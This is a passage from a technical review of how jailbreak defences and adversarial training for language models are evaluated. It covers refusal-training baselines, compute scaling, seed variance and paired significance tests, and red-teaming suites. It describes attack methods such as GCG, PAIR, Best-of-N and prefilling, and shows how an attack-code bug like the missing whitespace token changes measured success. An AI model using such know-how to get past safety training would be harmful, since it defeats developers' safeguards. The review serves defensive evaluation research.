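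Neither experiment shows whether DAT needs a diffusion model. Picking the best 16 of 1,000 prompts is a search for strong attacks, and the same search might work with paraphrases from an ordinary language model. Training CAT on 1,600 such paraphrases, filtered in the same way, would test this. Varying the number of candidates while still keeping 16 would show how much the search size matters.

### The missing baseline: refusal training without an attack

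Every method here that simulates attacks also fine-tunes the model to refuse harmful requests. To measure what the attack adds, researchers need a baseline trained on the same data with the same refusal loss, but without the attack. Many comparisons use only the original model as a baseline, so the benefit they attribute to the attack includes the benefit of ordinary fine-tuning.

Sheshadri and colleagues included this baseline. On Llama 3 8B, refusal training used a ninth as many passes as the full LAT recipe and achieved 80% to 93% of LAT's reduction in ASR under four attacks: GCG, prefilling, many-shot prompting combined with GCG, and AutoPrompt, an older token search. It left the MMLU score unchanged at about 64%, whereas LAT lowered it to 61%. LAT still had the lower ASR under all four attacks and, unlike refusal training alone, lowered it under PAIR. The inner attack therefore improves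 robustness, but much less than a comparison with the original Llama suggests.

The two runs were not matched on compute. A compute-matched run would show whether giving refusal training nine times as many updates closes some of the gap or only makes the model refuse more.

The result may not carry over to other models, since Xhonneux and colleagues' CAPO did not improve Gemma's robustness without its attack. The base model, the data and the loss all differed from the LAT experiment, and any of them could explain the different outcome. A study that skips the baseline therefore can't rely on another paper's baseline result.

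Hu and colleagues tested DAT without embedding shifts, which amounts to refusal training on DAT's prompts. Their Llama 3 models therefore cover three of the four conditions in a two-by-two design.

| | Original HarmBench requests | Diffusion prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No embedding attack | Not tested | GCG 20%, Best-of-N 88%, inpainting 23% |
| Embedding attack | CAT: GCG 4%, Best-of-N 0%, inpainting 88% | DAT: GCG 8%, Best-of-N 0%, inpainting 32% |

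The embedding attack accounts for DAT's resistance to Best-of-N, and the new prompts account for its resistance to inpainting. The comparison lacks a model fine-tuned on the same refusals as CAT but without the attack, so nobody can tell how much of CAT's low ASR under GCG comes from the attack and how much from the fine-tuning. That model would take the least compute of the four to train.

### How the cost of defence grows with model size

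Most comparisons of training methods use one or two model sizes, so they reveal little about how compute requirements change with scale. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, using Qwen2.5 and Pythia, a family of models trained on the same data. They mostly trained classifiers on tasks such as spotting spam, because success on these tasks is unambiguous and even tiny models can do them. In each round of adversarial training, they attacked 200 examples with GCG and then trained the model on 1,000 clean and attacked examples. They counted both the training and the search for attacks as defence compute.

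Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more compute in total, because each round used more. Large models therefore look better against small ones when the comparison matches the number of examples than when it matches compute, which favours the small models.

Howe and colleagues also compared the compute used by attackers and defenders. At every model size studied, when the defender doubled the compute for adversarial training, the attacker could keep a 2% success rate while less than doubling theirs, which gave the attacker the advantage. Attacking larger models took more compute for the same relative amount of defence, so the advantage could eventually pass to the defender if the trend continues. This projection applies to training against GCG. They point out that latent-space methods find attacks more efficiently and might change the balance.

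Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed their public data under a plan registered in advance. The measure was the defence compute needed to bring GCG's ASR down to 10% and keep it there at the next checkpoint, with accuracy on clean data within two points of its starting value. On the spam task, for a model with $N$ parameters,

$$C_{\text{defence}} \propto N^{0.60}, \qquad \text{training examples} \propto N^{-0.42}.$$

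A model ten times larger would therefore need about four times the compute, but only 38% as many examples. The 95% interval for the compute exponent is 0.42 to 0.78. Pythia's pretraining compute is proportional to $N$, so the defence's share of it fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. This is consistent with larger models being less compute-efficient, since the absolute amount of compute still rises. Three other tasks gave exponents between 0.35 and 0.49.

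The models were all binary classifiers, ranging from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. Llama 3 8B is about three times the size of the largest, and a chat model can fail in far more ways than a binary classifier, so the exponent does not predict how much compute it takes to defend a chat model.

The training recipe also changed with model size. Howe and colleagues trained small models for up to 60 rounds and the largest for five, and they strengthened the attacks more slowly for the small models. Canale notes that this probably inflated the compute figures for small models and made the exponent too low. The four smallest models shared a recipe and gave an exponent of 0.25, but the interval, −0.37 to 0.87, is too wide to show whether the recipe changes lowered the exponent.

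The choice of training attack mattered more than the exponent. No classifier of any size reached the 10% target when trained against random tokens instead of GCG, and the lowest ASRs under GCG were between 15% and 35%. Using more compute on a weak training attack may never give the robustness that a stronger one does, so two methods with equal budgets can still lack a common target at which to compare them.

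## Run-to-run variance and statistical significance

Two defences with the same base model, training data and budget can still get different attack success rates (ASRs) by chance. A test set contains only some of the behaviours that researchers could have chosen. A model that samples its responses may refuse a prompt once and comply the next time. Attacks such as GCG and Best-of-N involve randomness in their search. Training also depends on a random seed, which determines details such as the order of the examples.

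Beyer and colleagues observe that papers in this field rarely report uncertainty. When a paper does include error bars, they usually cover only some of the four sources.

| Error bar | Choice of behaviours | Sampled responses | Attack's random choices | Training seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial standard error for one model | Yes | Yes | Yes, if each behaviour gets its own attack run | No |
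| Spread over repeated responses to saved prompts | No | Yes | No | No |
| Spread over repeated attacks on one model | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Spread over training seeds, with a new attack on each model | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Uncertainty in a single ASR

If an attack succeeds on a share $\hat p$ of $n$ behaviours, the binomial standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

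When an attack succeeds 75 times out of 150, the standard error of its success rate is 4.1 percentage points, and Beyer and colleagues give a 95% interval of 41.7% to 58.3%. Some published tests use 40 behaviours, for which the standard error at the same success rate is 7.9 percentage points.

The standard error formula fails near 0% and 100%. Best-of-N had no successes in 100 against CAT, so the formula gives a standard error of zero, but an exact confidence interval extends to 3.6%. A small test can still refute a claim of strong robustness. If an attack succeeds on all 50 behaviours in a test, the exact interval for its success rate starts at 93%.

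With one attempt per behaviour, the binomial formula already includes the luck of that attempt. Let $p_i$ be the probability that one attempt at behaviour $i$ succeeds, and $p$ the average of these probabilities. Then

$$p(1-p)=\mathrm{Var}(p_i)+\mathbb{E}\bigl[p_i(1-p_i)\bigr].$$

The first term on the right comes from differences between behaviours, and the second from chance variation between attempts at the same behaviour. Averaging over $k$ attempts per behaviour divides only the second term by $k$.

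Suppose one defence fails 10% of the time on every behaviour, while another always fails on 10% of behaviours and never on the rest. With 100 behaviours and one response per behaviour, both measured failure rates have a standard error of 3 percentage points. Sampling ten responses per behaviour reduces the first defence's standard error to 0.95 points but leaves the second's at 3.

Treating those 1,000 responses as independent would give a standard error of 0.95 points for both defences, which is about a third of the correct value for the second. A clustered standard error corrects this by treating all the responses to one behaviour as a group. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluations, cites earlier work in which clustered standard errors were more than three times the usual ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*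 (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

Lowering the temperature makes results more repeatable. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), models switched between refusing and complying across repeated runs on an average of 7.8% of prompts at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. But a low temperature changes what the test measures, because deployed chatbots normally sample at higher temperatures. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Miller advises against changing the temperature to reduce variance and recommends sampling more answers instead.

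### Paired tests on shared behaviours

A comparison of two ASRs often uses a test that treats them as coming from separate sets of behaviours. With $n$ behaviours each and a pooled rate $\bar p$, the test statistic is

$$z=\frac{\hat p_1-\hat p_2}{\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)/n}}.$$

A gap is significant at the 5% level when $|z| > 1.96$, meaning that two equally robust defences would show a gap at least this large less than 5% of the time.

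Most papers test every defence on the same behaviours, which allows a stronger, paired test. Some requests are easy to elicit from almost any model and others are hard, and an unpaired test counts that variation as noise. A paired test removes it by looking only at behaviours where the defences differ. If $b$ behaviours break only the first defence and $c$ break only the second, McNemar's test uses

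$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}.$$

For example, suppose an attack breaks defence A on 20 of 100 behaviours and defence B on 30. The unpaired $z$ is 1.6, which isn't significant. If the attack breaks both defences on 18 of the behaviours, then it breaks only A on 2 and only B on 12, and the paired $z$ is 2.7. Pairing gives no advantage if the two defences' failures are unrelated. Miller recommends publishing the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation between the two models' scores, so that readers can see how much pairing helped.

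Pairing also reduces the number of behaviours a test needs. An unpaired test needs about 680 behaviours per defence for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between ASRs of 10% and 15%. Near 50%, where the binomial variance is highest, a five-point gap takes about 1,560. For a paired test, let $g$ be the true gap and $d$ the share of behaviours that break exactly one defence. The number needed is roughly

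$$n\approx 7.85\,\frac{d-g^2}{g^2}.$$

If $d$ is 9%, detecting a five-point gap requires about 275 behaviours, fewer than HarmBench's 400 text behaviours. The test still requires about 150 if every behaviour that breaks the better defence also breaks the worse one, which lowers $d$ to 5%. JailbreakBench's 100 behaviours are therefore too few to detect a five-point gap reliably.

### Which gaps in DAT's table could be luck

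Hu and colleagues tested each model on those 100 behaviours. They published ASRs but not which behaviours each attack broke, so readers can't run the paired test. But the ASRs limit how many broken behaviours two models can have in common, so readers can still calculate the lowest and highest p-values the test could produce.

| Comparison on Llama 3 8B | Behaviours broken | Unpaired $z$ | Unpaired p | Possible paired p |
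|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG: CAT and DAT | 4 and 8 | 1.2 | 0.23 | 0.13 to 0.39 |
| PAIR: MixAT-GCG and DAT | 3 and 8 | 1.6 | 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.23 |
| Best-of-all: MixAT-GCG and CAT | 77 and 88 | 2.0 | 0.04 | 0.001 to 0.09 |
| Best-of-all: DAT and MixAT-GCG | 36 and 77 | 5.8 | Below 0.0001 | Below 0.0001 |

However many behaviours break both models in each pair, CAT's lead over DAT under GCG is within the noise and DAT's best-of-all lead over MixAT-GCG is significant. MixAT-GCG's lead over CAT is less certain. The paper's table allows ten pairwise comparisons among five defences, and a common correction for that many tests lowers the significance threshold to 0.005. MixAT-GCG's lead would meet that threshold only if nearly all the behaviours that broke it also broke CAT.

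None of these tests accounts for training variance, because each row describes one trained model. If the ASR varied between training seeds with a standard deviation of $s$, the gap between one model from each method would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,s$. A seed standard deviation of about 15 points would make the 41-point best-of-all gap insignificant, even with an unlimited number of behaviours, and 1.5 points would do the same to the four-point gap under GCG.

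### o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on XSTest

Guan and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o1 improved on earlier models in both safety and over-refusal. The over-refusal claim rests partly on XSTest's 250 harmless prompts. Beyer and colleagues estimated from a chart that o1 answered 232 of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 222. An unpaired test of this difference gives $z = 1.55$ and $p = 0.12$, so Beyer and colleagues conclude that the public data alone don't establish an improvement on both measures.

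That conclusion is right for the published totals, but both models answered the same prompts, so a paired test could give a different result. o1 failed on 18 prompts and Claude on 28. If at least 13 of o1's 18 failures were on prompts that Claude also failed, o1's lead would be significant at the 5% level. If the two sets of failures didn't overlap, the p-value would be about 0.18. Publishing each model's result on each prompt would settle the question without new experiments.

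### How much repeated runs differ

Few studies train the same defence several times, so some of the evidence on training seeds comes from ordinary fine-tuning. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on two harmless instruction datasets. They repeated each run with five seeds and tested the models on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, the share of requests the model fulfilled ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds. This spread appears to include randomness from sampling the responses as well as from training.

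Fraser and colleagues' main finding, that fine-tuning made the models more harmful, held in every configuration. The effect of temperature on the Llama models was smaller, and the researchers note that someone using only one seed might have reached the opposite conclusion.

Runs with similar average scores can also differ on individual items. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, trained RoBERTa-large, an older and much smaller language model, with five seeds per task. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy varied by only 0.24 points around an average of 85%, but models trained with different seeds disagreed with each other on about 5% of questions on average. Two runs of a defence might likewise have the same ASR but fail on different behaviours. The same paper cites a count by Bethard in which 24 of 85 language-processing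 papers used a single fixed seed.

#### Repeated attacks

Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, tested a defence that strengthens refusal-related parts of a model by scaling their weights, without further training. They evaluated six models with five seeds and 100 GCG prompts each. The standard deviation of the share of safe responses was 1.8 to 4.8 percentage points for the original models and at most 3.6 points for the defended ones. The average gain was at least 19 points on every model, so variation between seeds can't explain it. It isn't clear whether they repeated the GCG search for each seed or only sampled new responses.

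Those standard deviations may understate how much results vary between evaluations. Across experiments in the same paper, the original Llama 3 8B gave safe responses to between 72% and 84% of GCG prompts. Chu and colleagues attribute small discrepancies of this kind to seed variance. But the standard deviation for this model was only 2.8 points, so a 12-point range suggests that the experiments also differed in some other way.

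A significant result can still mislead, as one comparison in the paper shows. Circuit breakers lowered Llama 3's safe-response rate under GCG from 84% to 65%, which gives an unpaired $z$ of 3.1. Hu and colleagues had instead found a large improvement, with GCG's ASR falling from 39% to 3%. Chance is unlikely to explain such opposite results. The two teams used different judges and prompts, and a larger sample doesn't reduce judge bias.

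For some attacks, results vary more with the random seed than with the choice of defence. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) attacks a model by perturbing its activations. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one of its two measures of success was 0.42, 0.56 and 0.65 with three seeds, while the other stayed between 0.92 and 0.98. The paper calls this variation not substantial, but the first measure's 23-point range is larger than most gaps between published defences. The paper's main results all use the first seed, which gave the lowest value, 0.42.

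#### Repeated training of a defence

Yu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on robustness training. They compared DACE and MAGIC on Qwen2.5 7B using three training seeds each, although one MAGIC run was the original published one. Two of the measures below come from WildJailbreak, a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts with adversarial wording.

| Measure | MAGIC, by seed | DACE, by seed | Gap between means |
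|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, WildJailbreak harmful prompts | 19.8%, 21.2%, 18.1% | 6.8%, 6.2%, 7.6% | 12.8 points |
| ASR, HarmBench adversarial prompts | 5.5%, 6.1%, 4.7% | 2.4%, 2.5%, 2.7% | 2.9 points |
| Compliance, WildJailbreak harmless prompts | 96.8%, 97.6%, 97.2% | 99.4%, 99.6%, 99.2% | 2.2 points |
| Compliance, XSTest | 94.5%, 93.6%, 94.4% | 94.0%, 94.4%, 94.0% | 0.03 points |

The safety gaps far exceed the variation between seeds. Yu and colleagues describe their core safety margins as one to two orders of magnitude larger than the spread, but the four they list are about 3 to 10 times the larger standard deviation. The XSTest difference is noise, as they say. But DACE's higher compliance on harmless WildJailbreak prompts exceeds the variation between seeds, so the runs don't support attributing every difference in benign compliance to chance.

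With three seeds per method and similar variance across seeds, the gap between two methods' mean scores has to exceed about 2.3 seed standard deviations to be significant at the 5% level. With five seeds, about 1.5 is enough. The standard deviation is also uncertain with so few runs, and with three seeds the true value could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate.

The repeated runs also did not include DACE's tests against unfamiliar attackers, which used one trained model per method. Under PAIR, the DACE model failed on 57 of 320 behaviours and the MAGIC model on 81, a difference that is significant for those two models ($p = 0.02$). Under GCG, they failed on 33 and 36, a difference that chance could easily explain.

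In a third example, changing the seed reverses a ranking. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares RepNoise and BECON, two safeguards for models with public weights, by how harmful a model becomes after an attacker fine-tunes it. The table gives harmful scores (lower is better) after 20 epochs, or passes through the attacker's data.

| Safeguard | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Mean | Standard deviation |
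|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | 15.7 | 44.4 | 36.9 | 32.3 | 14.8 |
| BECON | 27.5 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 25.6 | 1.7 |

The paper's main results used the first of three seeds, the only one in which RepNoise was better. BECON's average lead across the three is 6.8 points, which is smaller than its standard error of 8.6, so they don't show that BECON is better on average. But RepNoise's result depends heavily on the seed, and a developer might prefer BECON for its consistency alone.

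### Selecting the best result

Researchers usually train several versions of a model and report one. If they choose it by its score on the final test, part of that score is luck. Suppose ten checkpoints (saved versions of a model) all have a true ASR of 10%, and the researchers test each on a separate set of 100 behaviours. The lowest of the ten measured ASRs would average about 5.7%, but a new test of the selected checkpoint would give about 10%. Testing all ten on the same behaviours reduces this bias, because their sampling errors are then correlated, but doesn't remove it.

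Choosing the best seed lowers a method's reported ASR, just as choosing the best of many tuning trials does. Reporting only the best seed would give RepNoise an ASR of 15.7 and BECON 24.6, reversing their ranking by average ASR.

Choosing which results to repeat can also introduce bias. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* repeated the two attack settings in which RepNoise had beaten BECON, and the repeats overturned the ranking in one of them. But RepNoise's instability could also have affected the settings in which BECON won, and those results still come from one seed. It would be fairer to repeat every setting or a random subset.

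The same problem affects attack results. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* observes that papers often use variation across attack settings to choose parameters, and that the CodeAttack paper's abstract gives only a best-case figure. Reporting the strongest setting makes sense for a worst-case test if every defence faces the same settings and the budget includes the unsuccessful ones.

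Selection doesn't bias the final test results when it uses separate data. Researchers can choose checkpoints and training settings on development behaviours, then run the final test once on unused behaviours. They can still report the best seed if they also give the mean and the results for every seed.

### Dividing the compute between seeds, attacks and behaviours

A nested design trains each method with $S$ seeds, runs $R$ independent attacks on every trained model, and uses the same $n$ behaviours throughout. The variance of the measured gap between two methods is then approximately

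$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{gap})=\frac{2\sigma_T^2}{S}+\frac{\sigma_B^2}{n}+\frac{2\sigma_E^2}{nSR}.$$

Here $\sigma_T$ is the standard deviation of ASR between training seeds, $\sigma_B$ measures how much the true gap varies between behaviours, and $\sigma_E$ is the noise in one attack on one behaviour, including the sampled response. Adding behaviours doesn't reduce the first term, so a comparison of one trained model per method stays uncertain however large the test set is.

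The next table shows the standard error of the gap for four ways of dividing 300 attacks per method, assuming $\sigma_B$ is 40 points and $\sigma_E$ is 30. It compares a method that is sensitive to its training seed with one that isn't.

| Design for each method | $\sigma_T$ = 5 points | $\sigma_T$ = 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trained model, 300 behaviours, 1 attack each | 7.8 | 3.7 |
| 1 trained model, 100 behaviours, 3 attacks each | 8.5 | 4.9 |
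| 3 trained models, 100 behaviours, 1 attack each | 6.2 | 4.8 |
| 10 trained models, 30 behaviours, 1 attack each | 8.0 | 7.7 |

When training is noisy, using extra compute to train more models improves precision the most, up to a point, while testing more behaviours helps most when training is stable. Repeating the attack on the same model is never the best use of compute here, because attacking a newly trained model reduces the same attack noise and some of the training noise. The formula omits the possibility that each seed changes which behaviours a model resists, which would further favour training more models.

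Repeated attacks are still useful for estimating $\sigma_E$, and a subset of behaviours is enough for that. They matter more when an attack makes one random choice that affects every behaviour, such as a shared perturbation direction, because this adds a variance term that a larger test set doesn't reduce.

For many methods, training additional models takes little compute compared with the attacks. A full CAT run takes about 42 minutes on an A100, while attacking 100 behaviours with GCG takes about 33 hours, at 20 minutes each. Training three CAT models instead of one would therefore add less than an hour and a half to a GCG evaluation, if the total number of attacks stays the same. Additional R2D2 runs would add more, because R2D2 training takes far more compute.

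The standard deviation across seeds is usually unknown beforehand, so a reasonable start is three seeds per method on about 100 shared behaviours. The remaining compute should go to more behaviours if the seeds agree closely, and to more seeds if they don't. To calculate a confidence interval for the gap between methods, researchers can repeatedly resample both the trained models and the behaviours, keeping all the results for each behaviour together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* similarly resamples whole questions. It also checks that the procedure detects no difference between two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero.

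## Standard red-teaming suites and attack implementations

Repeated runs average out random variation, but they can't correct a mistake in the attack code, because every run contains the same mistake. A shared suite supplies parts of an evaluation, such as harmful requests, attack code and a judge, so teams don't each have to build their own.

### What each suite fixes and leaves open

HarmBench and JailbreakBench are benchmarks, and StrongREJECT combines a set of requests with a judge. PandaGuard (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) and *AdversariaLLM* (2025) are software toolboxes. The industry consortium MLCommons is developing a jailbreak benchmark, and *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) describes version 0.7.

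| Suite | Behaviours | Attacks | Budget | Judge | Over-refusal test | Defence-training split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 400 text behaviours | 18 | Each attack's own settings | Fine-tuned Llama 2 13B | None | 100 validation behaviours for tuning; test behaviours off limits |
| JailbreakBench | 100 | Any; stored prompts from four baselines | No limit; entries record queries | Llama 3 70B with fixed instructions | 100 harmless requests on matching topics | None |
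| StrongREJECT | 313, or a subset of 60 | Left to the user | Left to the user | Its own, prompted or fine-tuned | None | None |
| PandaGuard | Requests in several categories of harm | 19 | No common limit | Four to choose from | None | None |
| AdversariaLLM | The three sets above | 12 | Tracks queries, time and FLOPs; no common limit | 13 to choose from | XSTest and OR-Bench's hard subset | Repeatable random splits |
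| MLCommons 0.7 | Prompts from its AILuminate safety benchmark | Four families of single-turn attack | One turn, no access to model internals | AILuminate's group of judges | Not part of the score | None; attack prompts stay private |

None of these suites sets a common compute budget. AdversariaLLM comes closest because it records the compute used to find a prompt separately from the compute used to sample responses.

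Two suites can also use different values for the same setting. By default, JailbreakBench generates 150 tokens per response, while HarmBench generates 512. PandaGuard counts an attack as successful only if the judge gives the response the maximum score of 10. It also uses Llama 3.1 8B as the helper model for every attack and defence that needs one. Sharing one helper removes a difference between methods, but may disadvantage those designed for a stronger model.

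Chao and colleagues deliberately did not standardise attack code in JailbreakBench because they expect attacks to need changes for different defences. Their over-refusal check is rough, flagging a defence only if it refuses more than 90% of the harmless requests. Llama 2 refused over 60% of them with no added defence.

Version 0.5 of the MLCommons benchmark graded each system on ordinary prompts and again on jailbreak versions of the same prompts. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* introduced the difference between the two scores as the "Resilience Gap". The gap alone can be misleading. A system that is safe on 95% of ordinary prompts and 75% of jailbreaks has a larger gap than one that is safe on 60% and 50%, but it is safer in both conditions. MLCommons therefore reports both scores along with the gap.

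Version 0.7 of the MLCommons benchmark contains no scores because Maple and colleagues had not measured the judge's accuracy separately for each type of attack. They thought a ranking without this information could mislead readers. They instead published a classification that assigns every prompt to exactly one category according to how it manipulates the model. Benchmark designers can use these categories to balance attacks and to check whether a better score reflects a safer model or a different mix of attacks. MLCommons planned to release version 1.0 in the first quarter of 2026.

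### How implementation details change ASR

Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 2 7B using the first 100 HarmBench behaviours. Llama 2 begins each response with a token that represents a space. The tokenizer doesn't add this token to GCG's target string, so the evaluator has to insert it. GCG succeeded on 91% of behaviours within 250 steps when the researchers inserted the token and on 63% when they didn't.

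The reason is that GCG tries to make the target's first token the likeliest start of the response. Let $w$ be the whitespace token and $t_1$ the first word of the target. The probabilities of all possible first tokens add up to 1, so the loss on $t_1$ for a prompt $x$ satisfies

$$-\log p(t_1 \mid x) \;\ge\; -\log\bigl(1-p(w \mid x)\bigr).$$

If the model gives the whitespace token a probability of 99.9%, the loss on the first word is at least 6.9. Much of the attack's search then goes toward suppressing a space that is irrelevant to safety. In the experiment, the corrected version quickly reached less than half the loss of the faulty one. The error is hard to notice because converting tokens back to text usually removes the whitespace. Beyer and colleagues recommend comparing the model's output with the target token by token.

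A second experiment ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B with several plausible settings. The reference run used Meta's recommended chat template, a strict token filter and 16-bit weights. Each of the other runs changed one setting.

| Change from the reference run | ASR |
|---|---|
| None | 77% |
| Default template from the Hugging Face library | 85% |
| Token filter from nanoGCG, a common implementation | 78% |
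| Non-ASCII characters allowed | 73% |
| 8-bit weights | 71% |
| No system prompt | 47% |

Beyer and colleagues describe the 8-bit model's ASR as 14 points lower, but that figure is relative to the 85% run, which also used a different template. The change in precision alone accounts for 6 points. With 100 behaviours per run, an unpaired test shows a clear difference from the reference run only for the missing system prompt. The whitespace effect is also too large to be chance. The smaller gaps may be real, but this experiment can't establish that.

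Only some of these settings have a single correct choice. The template, precision and system prompt change the model under test, and developers may deploy it in more than one configuration. Evaluators can therefore compare defences fairly by keeping these settings the same for every defence, or by following each developer's instructions and reporting that they did. The whitespace token and the filter belong to the attack, and evaluators can set them incorrectly.

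A filter should reject token sequences that no typed text can produce, since users of a chat service can only send text. Earlier filters checked the attack's tokens in isolation, but a tokenizer can merge characters across the boundary between the attack and the surrounding text. In 3,000 GCG runs, *AdversariaLLM*'s filter rejected 2% more candidates than existing filters, and 94% of runs contained at least one of these additional rejections. A loose filter can therefore make ASR too high, the opposite of the whitespace error's effect.

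Even greedy decoding isn't fully repeatable. Many evaluations generate responses in batches to save time, and the standard software can produce different text for a prompt when it is batched than when it is run alone. For Llama 3.1 8B, batched responses matched the single-prompt output for all 256 tokens only 19% of the time. *AdversariaLLM*'s code raised this to 71%.

### Why a bug can make a defence look strong

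A broken attack and a robust model both produce refusals, and the software reports no error in either case. Suppose a researcher trains Llama 2 with a method that has no effect, tests it without the whitespace token and compares the result with a published ASR of 91%. The method would appear to prevent 31% of successful attacks.

Bugs that inflate ASR are probably easier to find than bugs that lower it, because they leave successful prompts that someone can inspect and retry. When ASR is low, there are mostly refusals to inspect, and a defence's developers have little reason to question a result in their favour.

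Testing the original model with the same code would show that the method is useless, since both versions would have an ASR of about 63%. But it wouldn't fully remove the bias from comparisons across base models. The whitespace error weakens attacks only on models that start their responses this way, so a defence built on Llama 2 would have an advantage over one built on a model that doesn't.

#### Rebuilding attacks from papers

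Shared code also matters because papers leave out details. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to turn jailbreak papers into working code. It reproduced 30 attacks under settings matched to the original papers, and its ASRs averaged only 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones.

Individual attacks differ from their published figures by more than that average, typically by 5.7 points, and range from 16 points below to 20 above. The procedure also favoured high results, because the agents made an extra round of repairs only when an attack fell more than 10 points short. These repairs raised the average by roughly two points. Attacks that exceeded their published ASR did not receive the same scrutiny.

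For five attacks, Fang and colleagues compared code written from the paper alone with code written from both the paper and the official implementation. The mean attack success rate was 66.5% without the official code and 86.3% with it, while the papers had reported 77.0%. Some of these attacks were chosen because reproductions of them had shown the largest gains, so the 20-point gap probably overstates the usual effect, but it is still larger than many of the differences between published defences.

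### The argument for standard suites

The case for standardisation is that shared tests make results comparable, and that comparable results accumulate into evidence of whether the field is making progress.

The first premise holds within a suite, and results for GCG on Llama 2 7B show why it is needed. GCG's attack success rate was 3% in Chao and colleagues' JailbreakBench tests, 32% in Mazeika and colleagues' HarmBench tests and 91% in Beyer and colleagues' corrected run. Chao and colleagues attribute their low figure mainly to harder behaviours and a stricter judge. The 91% figure is high partly because that run used many trials.

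Results from different suites remain hard to compare. GPT-4o had an overall ASR below 3% in PandaGuard's tests but a mean ASR of 74.5% in Fang and colleagues' tests. Both figures can be right because the attacks and judging rules differed. Using a shared suite also doesn't control for differences in base model or training effort.

If a suite adds an attack or changes its judge, old and new scores are no longer comparable unless someone retests the earlier models. JailbreakBench stores prompts and responses, so researchers can apply a new judge without repeating the attack. Testing a new attack still requires access to the original model, and companies change or withdraw commercial models. Schwinn and colleagues therefore want academic work to concentrate on open models. Fang and colleagues propose numbered releases, with tests that preserve comparisons with earlier versions.

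The third premise is the weakest. Beyer and colleagues say that public leaderboards and common limits on pixel changes made image-robustness research more reliable. Red-teaming suites for language models have no such common limit, so a falling attack success rate is evidence of progress only against the attacks in the suite.

### Objections to standard suites

Developers can fit a defence to a public suite, deliberately or through overlap in training data. Keeping the test private makes this harder. MLCommons doesn't disclose its attack prompts, partly to prevent misuse. But secrecy also makes errors harder to find. Beyer and colleagues could identify faulty filters in nanoGCG and HarmBench because the code was public. A reasonable compromise is to publish the code and some examples while keeping the final test prompts private.

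Fixed attacks can also greatly understate risk. Chao and colleagues protected Llama 2 with a perplexity filter, which blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability. PAIR and a popular hand-written template each had an ASR of 0%, and GCG had an ASR of 1%. A fourth attack, which combines a human-designed template with random search, reached 73%. A suite with only the first three would have made the filter look almost perfect. The 73% figure is still a lower bound on the worst case, because all the prompts came from attacks on the unprotected model.

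A larger suite reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. In Fang and colleagues' tests of 30 attacks, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B had a mean ASR of 9%, and half the attacks never succeeded. But one attack succeeded on 82% of behaviours, and the model would have looked much safer without it.

In practice, researchers often don't use the frameworks. Beyer and colleagues find that many new attacks still appear in purpose-built code. They blame frameworks that are inflexible, unreliable, or complicated in ways that hide differences between models and make errors harder to trace. Maintenance is also uncertain because academics get little career credit for it. These complaints are somewhat credible because members of the same team built AdversariaLLM and know the work involved.

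AI agents are making red-teaming suites easier to maintain. Fang and colleagues' system took 28 minutes on average to add an attack, and shared functions cut the code for attacks with official implementations from 22,714 lines to 9,549. But studies of robustness training need gradient-based attacks, such as GCG, and separate modules for defences, neither of which the system supported yet.

If every laboratory uses the same code, one bug can affect all their results, and agreement between papers is no longer independent confirmation. The error in the original inpainting code shows that this can happen. Running a second implementation on a small sample would be a useful check.

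### Do small or flawed tests matter?

Beyer and colleagues also acknowledge that small tests make research faster and affordable for more groups, and that they can be enough when an effect is large. Andriushchenko and colleagues, for example, used 50 requests to show convincingly that attacks adapted to each model reach very high ASRs. Careful selection can also make a small test more informative. Polo and colleagues estimated scores on MMLU, which has over 15,000 questions, from 100 selected questions.

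This addresses sampling error well. With 50 behaviours per defence, an unpaired test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 27 points when ASRs are near 50%. But the whitespace error alone changed ASR by 28 points, so a large effect in a small test can be statistically sound and still come from a bug. Beyer and colleagues suggest that new datasets include a small fixed set for development and reserve the full set for main claims, which would keep most of the savings.

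Their other counterargument is that machine learning has often advanced with imperfect measures. Salaudeen and Hardt found that image-classification architectures kept their ranking on a very different dataset. Image generation improved rapidly even though its standard metrics were biased and differed from human judgement.

These examples are less reassuring for jailbreak defences, because a defence's score depends on attacks that may be too weak. An image classifier's score doesn't depend on an opponent's skill at finding its mistakes, and people can see whether generated images have improved. Research on robust image classifiers is a closer precedent. Schwinn and colleagues note that the attacks that broke defences in that field often already existed when the defences appeared. Flawed measures may not stop progress altogether, but they seem to have wasted a lot of work there.

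### The case for simpler objectives

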